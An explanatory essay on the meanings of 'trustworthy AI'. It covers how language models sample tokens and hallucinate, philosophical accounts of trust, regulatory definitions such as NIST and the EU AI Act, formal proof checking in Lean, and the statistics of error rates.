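# What "trustworthy AI" can mean: perfect reliability or calibrated answers from generative models

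## How a generative model answers a question

A generative model is a computer program that produces new text, images or other material after training on many existing examples. Large language models are generative models that produce text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on them. People ask these chatbots about medicine, law, history and other people. Some of the answers are false, and a false answer usually reads as smoothly as a true one, so people want AI to be "trustworthy". The word has several meanings, and a system can be trustworthy in one sense but not in another. Telling these meanings apart requires some knowledge of how a model produces an answer.

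In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, the paper's first author. They told it to respond with the day and month only if it knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of them wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

### Tokens and their probabilities

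A language model processes text as tokens rather than as letters or words. A program called a tokenizer cuts the text into these tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary. *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026) puts the usual vocabulary size at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words and the rest fragments. The cuts can fall in odd places. *Date Fragments* (Bhatia, Peyrard and Zhao, 2025) tested several models' tokenizers on the string 10271606, meaning 27 October 1606. GPT-4o's tokenizer split it into 102, 716 and 06, none of which is a day, a month or a year. The tokenizer of OLMo, an open research model, split it into 10, 27, 16 and 06.

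Given the tokens so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the score of token $v$, its probability of coming next is

$$p(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_u e^{z_u}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential makes every probability positive, and the division makes them add up to one. For the birthday question the result might look like this. The numbers are made up, and the table assumes a tokenizer that keeps two-digit numbers whole.

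| First token of the answer | Probability | Where it probably leads |
|---|---|---|
| I | 0.10 | "I don't know" |
| 01 | 0.09 | a date such as 01-01 |
| 15 | 0.07 | a date such as 15-06 |
| 03 | 0.06 | a date such as 03-07 |
| the other 28 days of the month, together | 0.62 | some other date |
| every other token, together | 0.06 | something else |
| Total | 1.00 | |

The probabilities add up to one however often the training text mentioned Kalai's birthday. If it never did, the model can spread the probability thinly over many dates, but it still produces some text. "I don't know" is one of the texts it could produce, and the model assigns a probability to its first token just as it does to "01" and "15". A model could in principle put all its probability on "I don't know". Such a model would make no errors, as Kalai and colleagues note, but it would never give a birthday, even when the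 training text contained it.

### Choosing a token, and then the next

There are two basic ways to choose a word from the table. The first, greedy decoding, always takes the likeliest token. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates it with the opening "The capital of France is", after which "Paris" has a probability of 0.92 and is always chosen. With the birthday table, greedy decoding picks "I", and the answer is always "I don't know". If the first row were lowered from 0.10 to 0.08 and the difference added to the last row, the answer would always begin with "01" instead.

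The second way is to draw a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (Aboulalaâ, 2026) compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, divided into a piece for each token that is as long as the token's probability. In the birthday example, "I" has the longest single piece, but the dart lands on some day of the month 84 times in 100. Each throw can land in a different place, so an unchanged model can give three different answers to the same question.

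Developers can adjust the probabilities before a token is drawn. One way is to divide all the scores by a number $T$, called the temperature, before the softmax. Values below one raise the probabilities of the most likely tokens and lower those of the least likely. In the example, setting $T = 0.5$ raises the probability of "I" from 0.10 to about 0.25, if the other 28 days are equally likely and the last row is spread over thousands of tokens. Another common step removes the least likely tokens and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to one. According to Aboulalaâ, chatbots in 2026 normally draw tokens at random with these two adjustments. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google set the temperature to 1.0 by default for developers, DeepSeek reports 0.6, and several of the newest models no longer let users change it.

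Suppose the program draws "03". It adds that token to the text, and the model computes a new table of probabilities for the next token. The hyphen now has nearly all the probability, and after the hyphen, the probability is spread across the months. *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) describes this loop as running until the model produces a special end marker or the text reaches a maximum length. Each token affects the probabilities of later ones, so an early draw can determine much of the answer. For example, text that starts with "03-" hardly ever continues with "I don't know". An assistant that searches the web before answering adds the pages it finds to the text, which can change the probabilities drastically, but it still produces its answer through the same loop.

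The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. Suppose "03" has a probability of 0.06, the hyphen after it 0.98, and "07" after that 0.11, and that the end marker is then practically certain. The answer "03-07" has a probability of 0.06 × 0.98 × 0.11, or about 0.0065, so the model would give it roughly once in 155 tries.

### Probable text and true claims

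The 0.0065 measures how often this text will follow this question. It is not the model's estimate of the chance that Kalai was born on 3 July, and nothing in the calculation refers to Kalai. Aboulalaâ distinguishes between two events, "this token comes next" and "this assertion is true". A model that forecasts the first well may not be good at forecasting the second.

The probability of a text can differ from the probability that its claim is true. "03-07", "3 July" and "July 3rd" all make the same claim, so the probability of the claim, if it has one, is divided among them. Some of the 0.08 probability not given to "Paris" may belong to "a" or "known", which can begin true sentences, so it is not an 8% doubt about the capital of France. A more serious reason for the difference is that a false statement can be a very likely text, either because many people have written it or because it has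 the same form as many true ones, as with every date in the birthday table.

The likely text is often also the true one. The capitals of countries appear frequently in training text, and Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that models rarely get them wrong. But a model follows the same procedure when the likely text is false, and it produces the same kind of sentence.

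### Base model, post-training and hallucination

The scores come from training, which has two broad stages. In the first, pretraining, a computer adjusts billions of numbers inside the model so that it assigns high probabilities to the tokens that actually came next in a huge collection of text. One openly documented collection, Dolma, holds three trillion tokens, about 85 per cent of them from web pages, by Barolo's account. This stage produces a base model, which has learned only to predict text. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out that the training text carries no labels marking statements as true or false. The lack of labels hardly matters for spelling, which follows patterns the model can learn from examples, but a stranger's birthday follows no pattern. If a base model is given the words "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on" and the date wasn't in its training text,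 it will still tend to supply one, because dates usually follow such words.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it further on examples of good answers, and they adjust it so that answers that earn high rewards, from human raters or from automatic scoring, become more likely. Aboulalaâ gives the standard form of the reward step. In the ideal case, it multiplies the old probability of each answer $y$ by a factor that grows with its reward $r(y)$:

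$$p_{\text{new}}(y) \propto p_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

The number $\beta$ controls how closely the new model must stay to the old one. Suppose "I don't know" starts with probability 0.10 and all other answers share the remaining 0.90. If "I don't know" gets a reward $3\beta$ higher than every other answer, its probability is multiplied by $e^3$, about 20, and becomes 0.69 after all the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. If the other answers get that extra reward instead, the probability of "I don't know" drops to about half a per cent. Post-training can therefore greatly raise or lower the probability of an answer, but the model is still a set of probabilities over texts. Kalai and colleagues argue that, in practice, the usual scoring favours guessing.

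A hallucination is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. The three birthdays are examples, as are the replies that Kalai and colleagues got in November 2025 when they asked three finished assistants what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude an investment fund and DeepSeek "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all wrong. A misspelling is an error but not a hallucination, and "I don't know" is neither. A lucky guess isn't a hallucination either, because it is true. A model that picked a date at random could get Kalai's birthday right, with a 1-in-365 chance, but it would be using the same process that produced the three false dates, so a reader would have no good reason to rely on it.

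### Reliance, trust and trustworthiness

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* describes Richard Holton's account, in which relying on something means planning on it happening, without necessarily being certain that it will. A driver can rely on the car starting in the morning and still have doubts about the battery.

Trust is an attitude that most philosophers take to be reliance plus something more, though they disagree about what more it involves. One clue is that people feel betrayed when a friend breaks a promise but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, accordingly separates trust in persons from trust in objects, such as a skydiver's trust in a parachute, and finds reliance in both. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, hold that trust also requires the user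 to see some risk. On this view, a friend of Kalai's who already knew the date and asked the model for fun would not be trusting it.

A source's trustworthiness does not depend on whether people trust it. People trust some sources that do not deserve it and ignore others that do. Jacovi and colleagues define trustworthiness relative to a "contract", a particular behaviour that the user expects of the system. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it. The same model may keep one contract and break another, so a claim that a model is trustworthy is incomplete unless it specifies the contract.

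Trust in a source is warranted when the source has the properties the user needs and the user relies on it for good reason, not by luck. Jacovi and colleagues test the second condition by asking whether the user's trust could change if the system became worse at keeping its contract. They imagine someone who trusts a program's predictions because its screens look professional. If the predictions got worse but the screens stayed the same, that person's trust would not change, so it was unwarranted even while the predictions were good.

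### Five standards

What the contract should contain is still an open question. For a system that people consult for facts, "trustworthy" could mean meeting any of at least five standards.

1. It is never wrong. Within a stated range of questions, the model gives no false answer.
2. It is rarely wrong. The share of false answers in a stated set stays below some figure, such as one in a hundred.
3. It could not easily be wrong. Pritchard asks this of a parachute. One that opens 99 times in 100, but comes close to jamming at every pull of the cord, passes a count of successes and fails this standard.
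4. It is right as often as it says. Of the answers the model gives with 80 per cent confidence, 80 per cent are true, and likewise at every other level.
5. It answers only when sure enough. Where the chance of being right is too low, given what an error would cost, the model declines. The birthday question, with its request for a date only if the model knew it, was a plain-language version of this standard.

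## What definitions of trustworthy AI ask for

Most definitions of trustworthy AI address error, but they also require privacy, fairness, security and someone to hold responsible. They rarely choose among the five standards for error. Most let whoever builds, buys or uses the system decide how much error is tolerable, and they differ mainly in what the user must be able to find out about it.

### Official definitions

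The broadest definition comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Their *Trustworthiness* (2022), a short vocabulary for computer systems in general, defines trustworthiness as the "ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way". This permits as much error as stakeholders expect, which is none for a pocket calculator but some for a weather forecast. Performance must also be verifiable, so a chatbot that answered every question correctly would not qualify unless someone could measure its performance and show the evidence.

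One weakness is that a developer could meet expectations by lowering them. If a company warns users that its chatbot is often wrong, and tests confirm the warning, the chatbot does what they expect. But this works only if "expectations" means what people predict rather than what they need.

Reliability, a term in the same vocabulary, sounds stricter. A reliable system must do what is required of it "without failure" over a stated period and in stated conditions. The requirement may itself allow for errors, so "without failure" does not always mean perfection within those limits. If a speech-recognition program has to get 95 words in 100 right, a single wrong word is not a failure. Reliability is only one of 15 characteristics that ISO/IEC gives as examples, and which of them apply depends on the product.

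The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) adopts this definition of reliability and gives it more weight. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and makes one, "valid and reliable", a necessary condition. A system is valid if objective evidence confirms that it meets the requirements of a specific intended use. A system that is bad at its task therefore cannot make up for it by being private or fair. NIST describes reliability as a goal of "overall correctness" under expected conditions, but leaves the "precise threshold values" to human judgment. It asks for test questions that represent real use and notes that some failures do more harm than others. Two wrong drug doses in a thousand answers could be worse than fifty wrong film dates. NIST is now revising the framework.

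The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI came closer to the idea of stated confidence in its non-binding *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019). The group accepted that some systems will occasionally be wrong, and asked that a system indicate how likely errors are when it cannot avoid them. This is close to the fourth standard, that a system be right as often as it says it is, because an indication of likely error is of little use unless it is accurate.

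*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers to ensure that high-risk systems reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Developers must state the level of accuracy and the metric used to measure it in the system's instructions. The act gives no figure, but *Recital 74*, in the preamble, ties the appropriate level to the system's intended purpose and the state of the art. A level that is acceptable today could therefore become unacceptable when better systems arrive.

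A declared accuracy is an average. If the instructions for a hospital's triage program declare 95 per cent, a nurse knows that about 5 answers in 100 will be wrong, provided the patients resemble those in the test, but not which 5. The expert group's wording can cover a warning about a particular answer, which would be more useful to the nurse.

No developer has to comply with Article 15 yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the act in July, applies the article from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and medical devices. One reason for the change was that technical standards were late. Before the amendment passed, Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, listed a European standard on accuracy and robustness as still in development. Even when the article applies, it will not cover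 most chatbot errors, such as a wrong birthday, because most conversations with chatbots are not high-risk uses.

### The most useful model

Jacovi and colleagues use "contract" to mean the behaviour that a user expects of a system. Like the ISO/IEC definition, this does not specify what that behaviour is, so any of the five standards could serve as the contract.

Vashistha and Farahi (2024), in *U-Trustworthy Models*, fill the blank with something definite: no other model may be more useful for the decision at hand. They consider models that give each case a score, such as a chance of rain. The user turns the score into a yes-or-no decision by acting whenever it reaches some cut-off. A utility function $U$ states how good or bad each outcome is for the user. Let $U^{(m)}_f$ be the average utility that the user gets from model $f$ with the best possible cut-off. A model $\tilde f$ is then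 U-trustworthy if

$$U^{(m)}_{f} \le U^{(m)}_{\tilde f}$$

for every other model $f$ and every utility function in a stated class.

This definition departs from the common view that a trustworthy model must be calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, it rains on 70 per cent of the days given a 70 per cent chance of rain. But calibrated forecasts can be less useful than uncalibrated ones. Suppose half the days in a town are dull, with an 80 per cent chance of rain, and half are bright, with a 20 per cent chance. Forecaster A announces 50 per cent every day. A is perfectly calibrated, because it rains on half of all days, but is no help in deciding when to take an umbrella. Forecaster B announces 30 per cent on dull days and 10 per cent on bright ones. B is poorly calibrated, but someone who takes an umbrella only when B announces 30 per cent makes the right choice on 80 per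 cent of days, compared with 50 per cent using A's forecasts.

Vashistha and Farahi prove in general that, for decisions of this kind, a model that ranks cases in the true order of risk is U-trustworthy, whatever probabilities it assigns. They also ran a simulation with 400 data sets of 15,000 cases each. A miscalibrated model with the right ranking achieved about the same maximum utility as an ideal model that used the true probabilities. A calibrated model they built as a counterexample consistently achieved less. Calibration is thus neither necessary nor sufficient for U-trustworthiness.

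The definition allows any error that no model could avoid. In the made-up town, even the ideal forecaster leads people to the wrong choice on a fifth of days. A user may also care more about how much harm errors do than about how many there are. Suppose that getting soaked is nine times as bad as carrying an umbrella for nothing. Taking an umbrella every day is then the wrong choice on half of all days, but it does half as much harm on average as taking one only on dull days. A and B are equally good for this user. B still ranks above A under the definition, because a U-trustworthy model has to be the best, or tied for best, for every user in the class.

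The theorem assumes that the user applies the best possible cut-off to B's forecasts. Someone who took B's numbers at face value, and carried an umbrella only when B put the chance of rain above 50%, would never carry one. To find the right cut-off, the user needs a record of B's past forecasts. A bank or a hospital may have such a record for its own model, but a person who asks a chatbot a single question doesn't, so that person needs the stated probability to match how often such answers are correct. The theorem is sound, but it gives no reason to drop calibration for answers that people read one at a time.

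### Error bars and agreed margins

Scientists who simulate epidemics or the weather have long had to decide when to trust a program whose predictions are never exactly right. Highfield (2026), in *How Science Works*, describes the three parts of their usual procedure. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation checks that the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. Uncertainty quantification works out how much the result could vary, given everything that isn't known exactly.

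Peter Coveney of University College London and colleagues did this for CovidSim, a simulation that helped shape British lockdown policy in 2020. The team chose 60 of the program's 940 parameters, gave each a range of plausible values and ran the program thousands of times with different combinations. Only 19 of the 60 dominated the predictions. Just three of those caused at least half, and up to two-thirds, of the spread in predicted deaths. In one scenario, the average death toll across all the runs was almost double the figure from the single run in Imperial College's report. Verification comes close to requiring zero error in the program's mathematics, but the predictions are expected to come with a range that reflects their uncertainty.

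The method does not carry over easily to language models. A parameter in CovidSim represents a specific quantity, such as the time before an infected person becomes infectious, so experts can say which values are plausible. A single weight among the billions in a language model has no such meaning. In October 2026 Coveney and Wouter Edeling proposed a way to estimate how uncertainty in a trained network's weights affects some of its predictions. As Highfield notes, nobody has yet shown that it can detect a chatbot's hallucinations.

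In March and April 2026, for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners at companies that build software with generative AI, in fields from banking to defence. The interviewees largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it is supposed to do, consistently, and nothing else. They disagreed about how to achieve this. Some judge a system by its results in use, some test it in stages before release, and some treat the model as untrustworthy and surround it with software that limits what it can see and do.

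The strictest target in the interviews was $10^{-8}$ failures per hour, which an architect gave for driver-assistance systems. That is one failure in about 11,000 years of continuous driving. Even at that rate, a million cars each driven for an hour a day would have one failure about every hundred days.

Bosch and colleagues use "statistical trust" for a more relaxed approach, in which a system succeeds if it stays within an agreed margin of error. An architect of defence surveillance systems told them that success is "no longer digital, on or off". A system may try a hundred times, as long as it reaches an acceptable result quickly enough, and engineers keep checking that its behaviour has not drifted. An interviewee at a renewable-energy company compared this to a weather forecast, which is right more often than not and better than someone's guess.

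The defence architect accepted variation in wording but not in facts, which the architect's organisation keeps in a conventional data layer that the language model only interprets. This kind of statistical trust doesn't help with a chatbot that supplies the facts itself. Even for defence systems, according to the architect, customers struggle to say what margin they would accept. A development lead in aviation described what Bosch and colleagues call the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which a system is right most of the time but still untrustworthy because nobody can tell which outputs are wrong. The eighteen interviews were chosen for variety, so they show that these views exist but not how common they are.

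### Trust in persons and in objects

Carina Newen, Emmanuel Müller and Albert Newen proposed in 2025 to replace the yes-or-no question with a profile. According to a press release, AlphaGalileo's *Six Criteria for the Reliability of AI*, the profile has six dimensions:

- how well the system performs its core task, and whether anyone checks this
- how transparent its processes are
- how uncertain its data and models are
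- how far it is physical or virtual
- how far the user communicates with it
- how far it can have an obligation to the user.

An error rate alone can't show whether a system is trustworthy, because a system can do well on one dimension and badly on another. A calculator, for example, is excellent at its core task but cannot have obligations. The team finds that current systems such as ChatGPT and self-driving cars have severe deficits in most dimensions.

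Many philosophers consider obligation central to trust between people. In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), Annette Baier argued that to trust people is to rely on their goodwill. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, in her example, used his regular habits as a clock, but they were relying on his habits rather than his goodwill. Katherine Hawley, in *Trust, Distrust and Commitment* (2014), replaced goodwill with commitment. On her account, to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it, and to rely on them to meet it.

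Neither account sets an error rate. A doctor who makes a careful but mistaken diagnosis has not betrayed anyone. But if trust requires goodwill or commitment, a chatbot cannot earn it by being accurate. Mark Ryan concluded in *In AI We Trust* (2020) that people can rely on AI but can trust only the people and organisations behind it. Albert Newen likewise thinks it makes no sense to expect a chatbot to keep promises.

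Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues replied in *Keep trusting!* (2024) that a definition of trustworthiness for AI need not be the same as the one for humans. It could combine reliability with features such as transparency, fairness and respect for people's autonomy. ISO/IEC applies the term "trustworthiness" to products and data as well as organisations. Pritchard also allows for trust in objects, but argues that generative AI does not deserve even that kind of trust.

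The dispute is more about who is responsible for an error than about how many errors are acceptable. Someone who trusts only the developer still needs to know what the developer has promised to do. A company commits to very little when it warns that its chatbot "can make mistakes", but it makes a commitment it can break when it says the chatbot correctly answers 99 in 100 questions of a certain kind.

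### A calculator, a weather forecaster and a chatbot

The table applies each definition to three sources. The first is a calculator that always adds whole numbers correctly. The second is a weather forecaster whose stated chances of rain match how often it rains, and who ranks days from least to most likely to rain as well as any rival could. The third is a chatbot that answers 80 of 100 history questions correctly and gives all 100 answers in the same confident tone. The table treats Article 15 as if it covered all three.

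| Definition | Calculator | Weather forecaster | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC: meets expectations, verifiably | Passes | Passes, if people expect chances and not certainties | Passes only if people expect 20 errors in 100 |
| NIST: valid and reliable for its use | Passes | Passes | Depends on the threshold for that use |
| EU expert group: indicates how likely errors are | Has no errors to indicate | Passes | Fails |
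| Article 15: appropriate and declared accuracy | Passes, once declared | Passes, once declared | Passes, if 80 per cent suits the purpose and the developer declares it |
| U-trustworthiness: no model is more useful | Passes | Passes | Fails, if a rival's scores help to separate true answers from false ones |
| Uncertainty quantification: an honest range | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Statistical trust: stays within an agreed margin | Passes | Passes | Passes, if the margin allows 20 errors in 100 |
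| Hawley: meets its commitments | Not a candidate | Only the weather service is a candidate | Only the developer is a candidate |

None of these definitions requires every system to be free of error. The closest is the ISO/IEC definition of reliability, which NIST repeats and which includes the phrase "without failure", but both bodies let someone else decide what counts as a failure. The calculator has to add whole numbers perfectly because its users need it to, but they accept a rounded answer for 1 ÷ 3.

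ISO/IEC, NIST, Article 15, Jacovi and colleagues' contract, and statistical trust all let the use determine how much error is tolerable. Under U-trustworthiness, that depends on how bad errors would be for the user and on what the best possible model could achieve. The expert group's guidelines and uncertainty quantification also set no limit on error, but they require some indication of how wrong a result might be.

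That requirement separates the chatbot from the forecaster. Once somebody decides that 80 per cent accuracy is enough, the chatbot can pass every definition based only on its overall record. But a student who asks it one question and gets a confident answer cannot tell whether that answer is among the 20 per cent that are wrong.

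## Reliability: never wrong, or rarely wrong

The student would not have this problem with a source that was never wrong, just as people don't wonder which of a calculator's sums to believe. Perfect reliability, the first of the five standards, has two further advantages over a low error rate. People can work through a thousand steps, each relying on the answer before it, and the final result will still be right. Attackers also have no way to make the system fail, because there is no question it gets wrong. If a system fails on even one question in a million, an attacker who finds that question can ask it repeatedly.

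### A system that never errs

A system that is never wrong is easy to build if it only has to answer a narrow range of questions. Kalai and colleagues describe one that looks up fixed questions, such as "What is the chemical symbol for gold?", in a database, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and otherwise outputs "I don't know". They use this system, which never hallucinates, to show that other writers' claim that hallucinations are inevitable holds only for base models.

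The drawback is that the system declines most questions. Its entries also have to be true and stay true, which is harder to ensure for a country's prime minister than for the chemical symbol for gold. A strict lookup also finds nothing if the user words a stored question differently, for example by typing "what do chemists write for gold?" Developers could add a language model to work out which stored question the user means, but the model might pick the wrong one, so the system would no longer be perfectly reliable.

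### Proof checking

Mathematics offers a much wider range. A formal proof spells out every step in a language with exact rules, so a computer can check it. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes Lean as the most popular program for this among mathematicians. A part of Lean called the kernel accepts only the steps that the rules of logic permit. This check is mechanical, even though finding a proof can take years. A model can therefore propose a thousand proofs, 999 of them wrong, and the user need only look at the one that passes. The model's error rate affects how long the search takes but not whether an accepted proof is correct.

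People used to write formal proofs by hand. By Hales's account, the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 work-years and was 500,000 lines long. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its AI had written a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

On 20 November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge had found it with Anthropic's Claude, and it consisted of 17 million lines of Lean. No referee could read that much, but within a day Lean's users had certified it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) applies four tests, which a blog about Lean had proposed earlier that month:

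1. The formal statement has to be the Riemann hypothesis. It was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, and experts had vetted it.
2. The code has to compile. Dozens of people compiled it and got the same file.
3. The code has to prove that statement and not a similar one. Two independent tools compared them and found them identical.
4. The proof has to be valid. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did several checkers that other people had written in different programming languages.

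A proof can also seem valid because it assumes what it should prove. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found that the main theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026) repeated the main checks on another university's computers and got the same result.

The Lean code had already shown that the proof was correct, so people could know this without understanding the proof. Rubinstein's guide for human readers, 265 pages in its draft of 22 November, still relied on thirteen hypotheses that it did not prove.

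### What a proof checker leaves open

The kernel can't tell whether the formal statement is the one people had in mind. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), the blog post that proposed the four tests, gives an example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \ge 3$,

$$a^n + b^n \ne c^n.$$

In Lean the natural numbers include zero, so a statement of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't require positive numbers is false, with $a = b = c = 0$ as a counterexample. This mistake is harmless, because nobody can prove a false statement. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove is more dangerous. If someone required positive numbers but wrote $n = 4$ instead of $n \ge 3$, Lean would accept a proof of just that case, which Fermat solved in the seventeenth century.

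Readers may also easily assume that if a paper comes with Lean code, its main theorem has been proved in Lean. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of the 290, according to Xena, the code does not even state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every paper's main theorem.

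Even an expert may struggle to check a statement. Stating the classification of finite simple groups, which another company's AI formalised, takes about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Riemann hypothesis was an easier case because Mathlib already had the definitions.

A Lean proof doesn't show that the prose accompanying it is correct either. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, argue that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not follow the written proof it was supposed to translate. They also prove that resolving the ambiguities of mathematical prose is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so experts can still agree on what a particular theorem means. A theorem whose formal statement is right also stands even if the Lean proof differs from the written one, but anyone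 who wants to rely on the written proof still has to read it.

The checker itself can have bugs. The Collatz conjecture says that any positive whole number will eventually reach 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an invalid disproof, produced with AI assistance, that Lean accepted. Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the disproof exploited a bug in Lean's kernel, which the developers fixed within an hour of the report. A week-old version of nanoda, an independent checker, had also accepted the disproof.

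Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, compares a second checker to a spare car that people tow everywhere, only for it to fail to start. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main one had missed. De Moura draws the milder lesson that users should keep their checkers up to date, since fooling both programs took two unrelated bugs and nanoda's had already been fixed in the current version.

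Lean's developers have since built a checker called con-leche, which comes with a proof that it cannot accept a contradiction, provided that the set theory behind that proof is consistent (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). A bug in the software that runs con-leche could still cause an error, so the developers also translated con-leche into a second programming language. Both versions accepted the Riemann proof. There is now much less doubt about that proof than about a long proof that only a few referees have read.

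The greatest limit of proof is the range of questions it can settle. No axioms imply the date of Kalai's birthday. A program could prove that a certain register gives a certain date, but a clerk may have written down the wrong one. Most questions that people ask chatbots, about medicine, history or the news, can't be settled by proof either.

### Proved guarantees for AI systems

Some researchers want to apply the same method to what AI systems do. In *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued that people should run a powerful AI only if there is a proof that it meets stated safety requirements. An AI could find the proof, however complicated, and people would need to trust only the program that checks it.

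David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues set out a general version with three parts in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect the world. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier supplies a proof that the system meets the specification, assuming the world model is right. The guarantee may be an upper limit on the probability of harm rather than ruling out harm entirely.

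Suppose an AI system controls an insulin pump. The world model describes how a patient's blood sugar responds to food and insulin, and the specification requires blood sugar to stay above 4 millimoles per litre. The verifier proves that no dose the system can give will break this rule. If the model leaves out exercise, a long run may lower the patient's blood sugar to a dangerous 3, even though the proof contains no mistake.

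Andrew Dickson made this kind of objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). A proof is about symbols, and only measurement can show how well those symbols fit the physical world. Many of the most feared harms from AI involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model in enough detail. Supporters can reply that a world model may be cautious instead of detailed. The pump's model could allow for any amount of exercise that a human body can manage, and the system would then give smaller doses. That works for a pump because blood sugar can fall in only a limited number of ways. It is much harder for a chatbot that gives advice on any subject, since its specification would have to define what counts as a true answer.

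### Counting errors

Where proof isn't feasible, the usual alternative is the second standard, being rarely wrong. An error rate is the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, and there are several ways to count opportunities.

Suppose a chatbot gets 100 questions, declines 20 and answers 80. Each answer makes ten claims, and eight answers contain one false claim each. Users need five answers for each of 16 tasks, and the eight flawed answers affect eight different tasks.

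| Error rate | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Per claim | 8 of 800 | 1% |
| Per question | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Per answer given | 8 of 80 | 10% |
| Per task | 8 of 16 | 50% |

The method used in the AA-Omniscience benchmark, a test of factual knowledge, would give a fifth figure. It divides wrong answers by all responses that were not correct, which here gives 8 of 28, or 29 per cent.

All of these figures are valid, but a developer can choose the most flattering one. Without making the chatbot more knowledgeable, a developer can also lower its error rate per question by having it decline more of the hard ones, or its error rate per claim by having it pad answers with safe claims. None of the figures includes near misses, which matter for modal safety, the idea that a source could not easily have been wrong.

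Small error rates add up over a long task. If each step goes wrong with probability $p$, and the errors are independent, the chance of $k$ steps without an error is $(1-p)^k$. With a 1 per cent error rate and 100 steps, this is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37 per cent. To have a 99 per cent chance of 100 error-free steps, a system needs an error rate of about 1 in 10,000 per step. If the system catches and repairs nine errors in ten along the way, the rate of uncorrected errors drops from 1 to 0.1 per cent, and the chance of finishing with no uncorrected errors rises to about 90 per cent. If errors tend to occur together in the same runs, more runs will be error-free than the formula predicts for the same average error rate.

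### What a clean test shows

Suppose a hospital puts 300 questions to a chatbot and finds no errors. The true error rate need not be zero. If it is $p$, the chance of $n$ independent answers without an error is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for $p$ gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 300 clean answers the limit is about 1 per cent. If the true rate were higher than that, a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

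The rule assumes that the test questions are a random sample of the questions people will ask. Three hundred versions of one question are closer to one independent question than to 300. The hospital also learns little about how reliably the model answers patients' questions if doctors wrote the test.

Showing that an error rate is very low takes an enormous test. Suppose a company wants to show that its chatbot recommends a dangerous drug dose in fewer than one in a million answers. It would have to check three million answers and find no dangerous dose in any of them. A pharmacist who spent a minute on each answer would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work. If the company replaced the model in the meantime, it would have to start the test again.

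This problem is older than chatbots. Ricky Butler and George Finelli worked at NASA, where engineers wanted flight software to fail less than once in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), they argued that no practical amount of testing could show that software met this standard. By the rule of three, showing it with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on a single machine.

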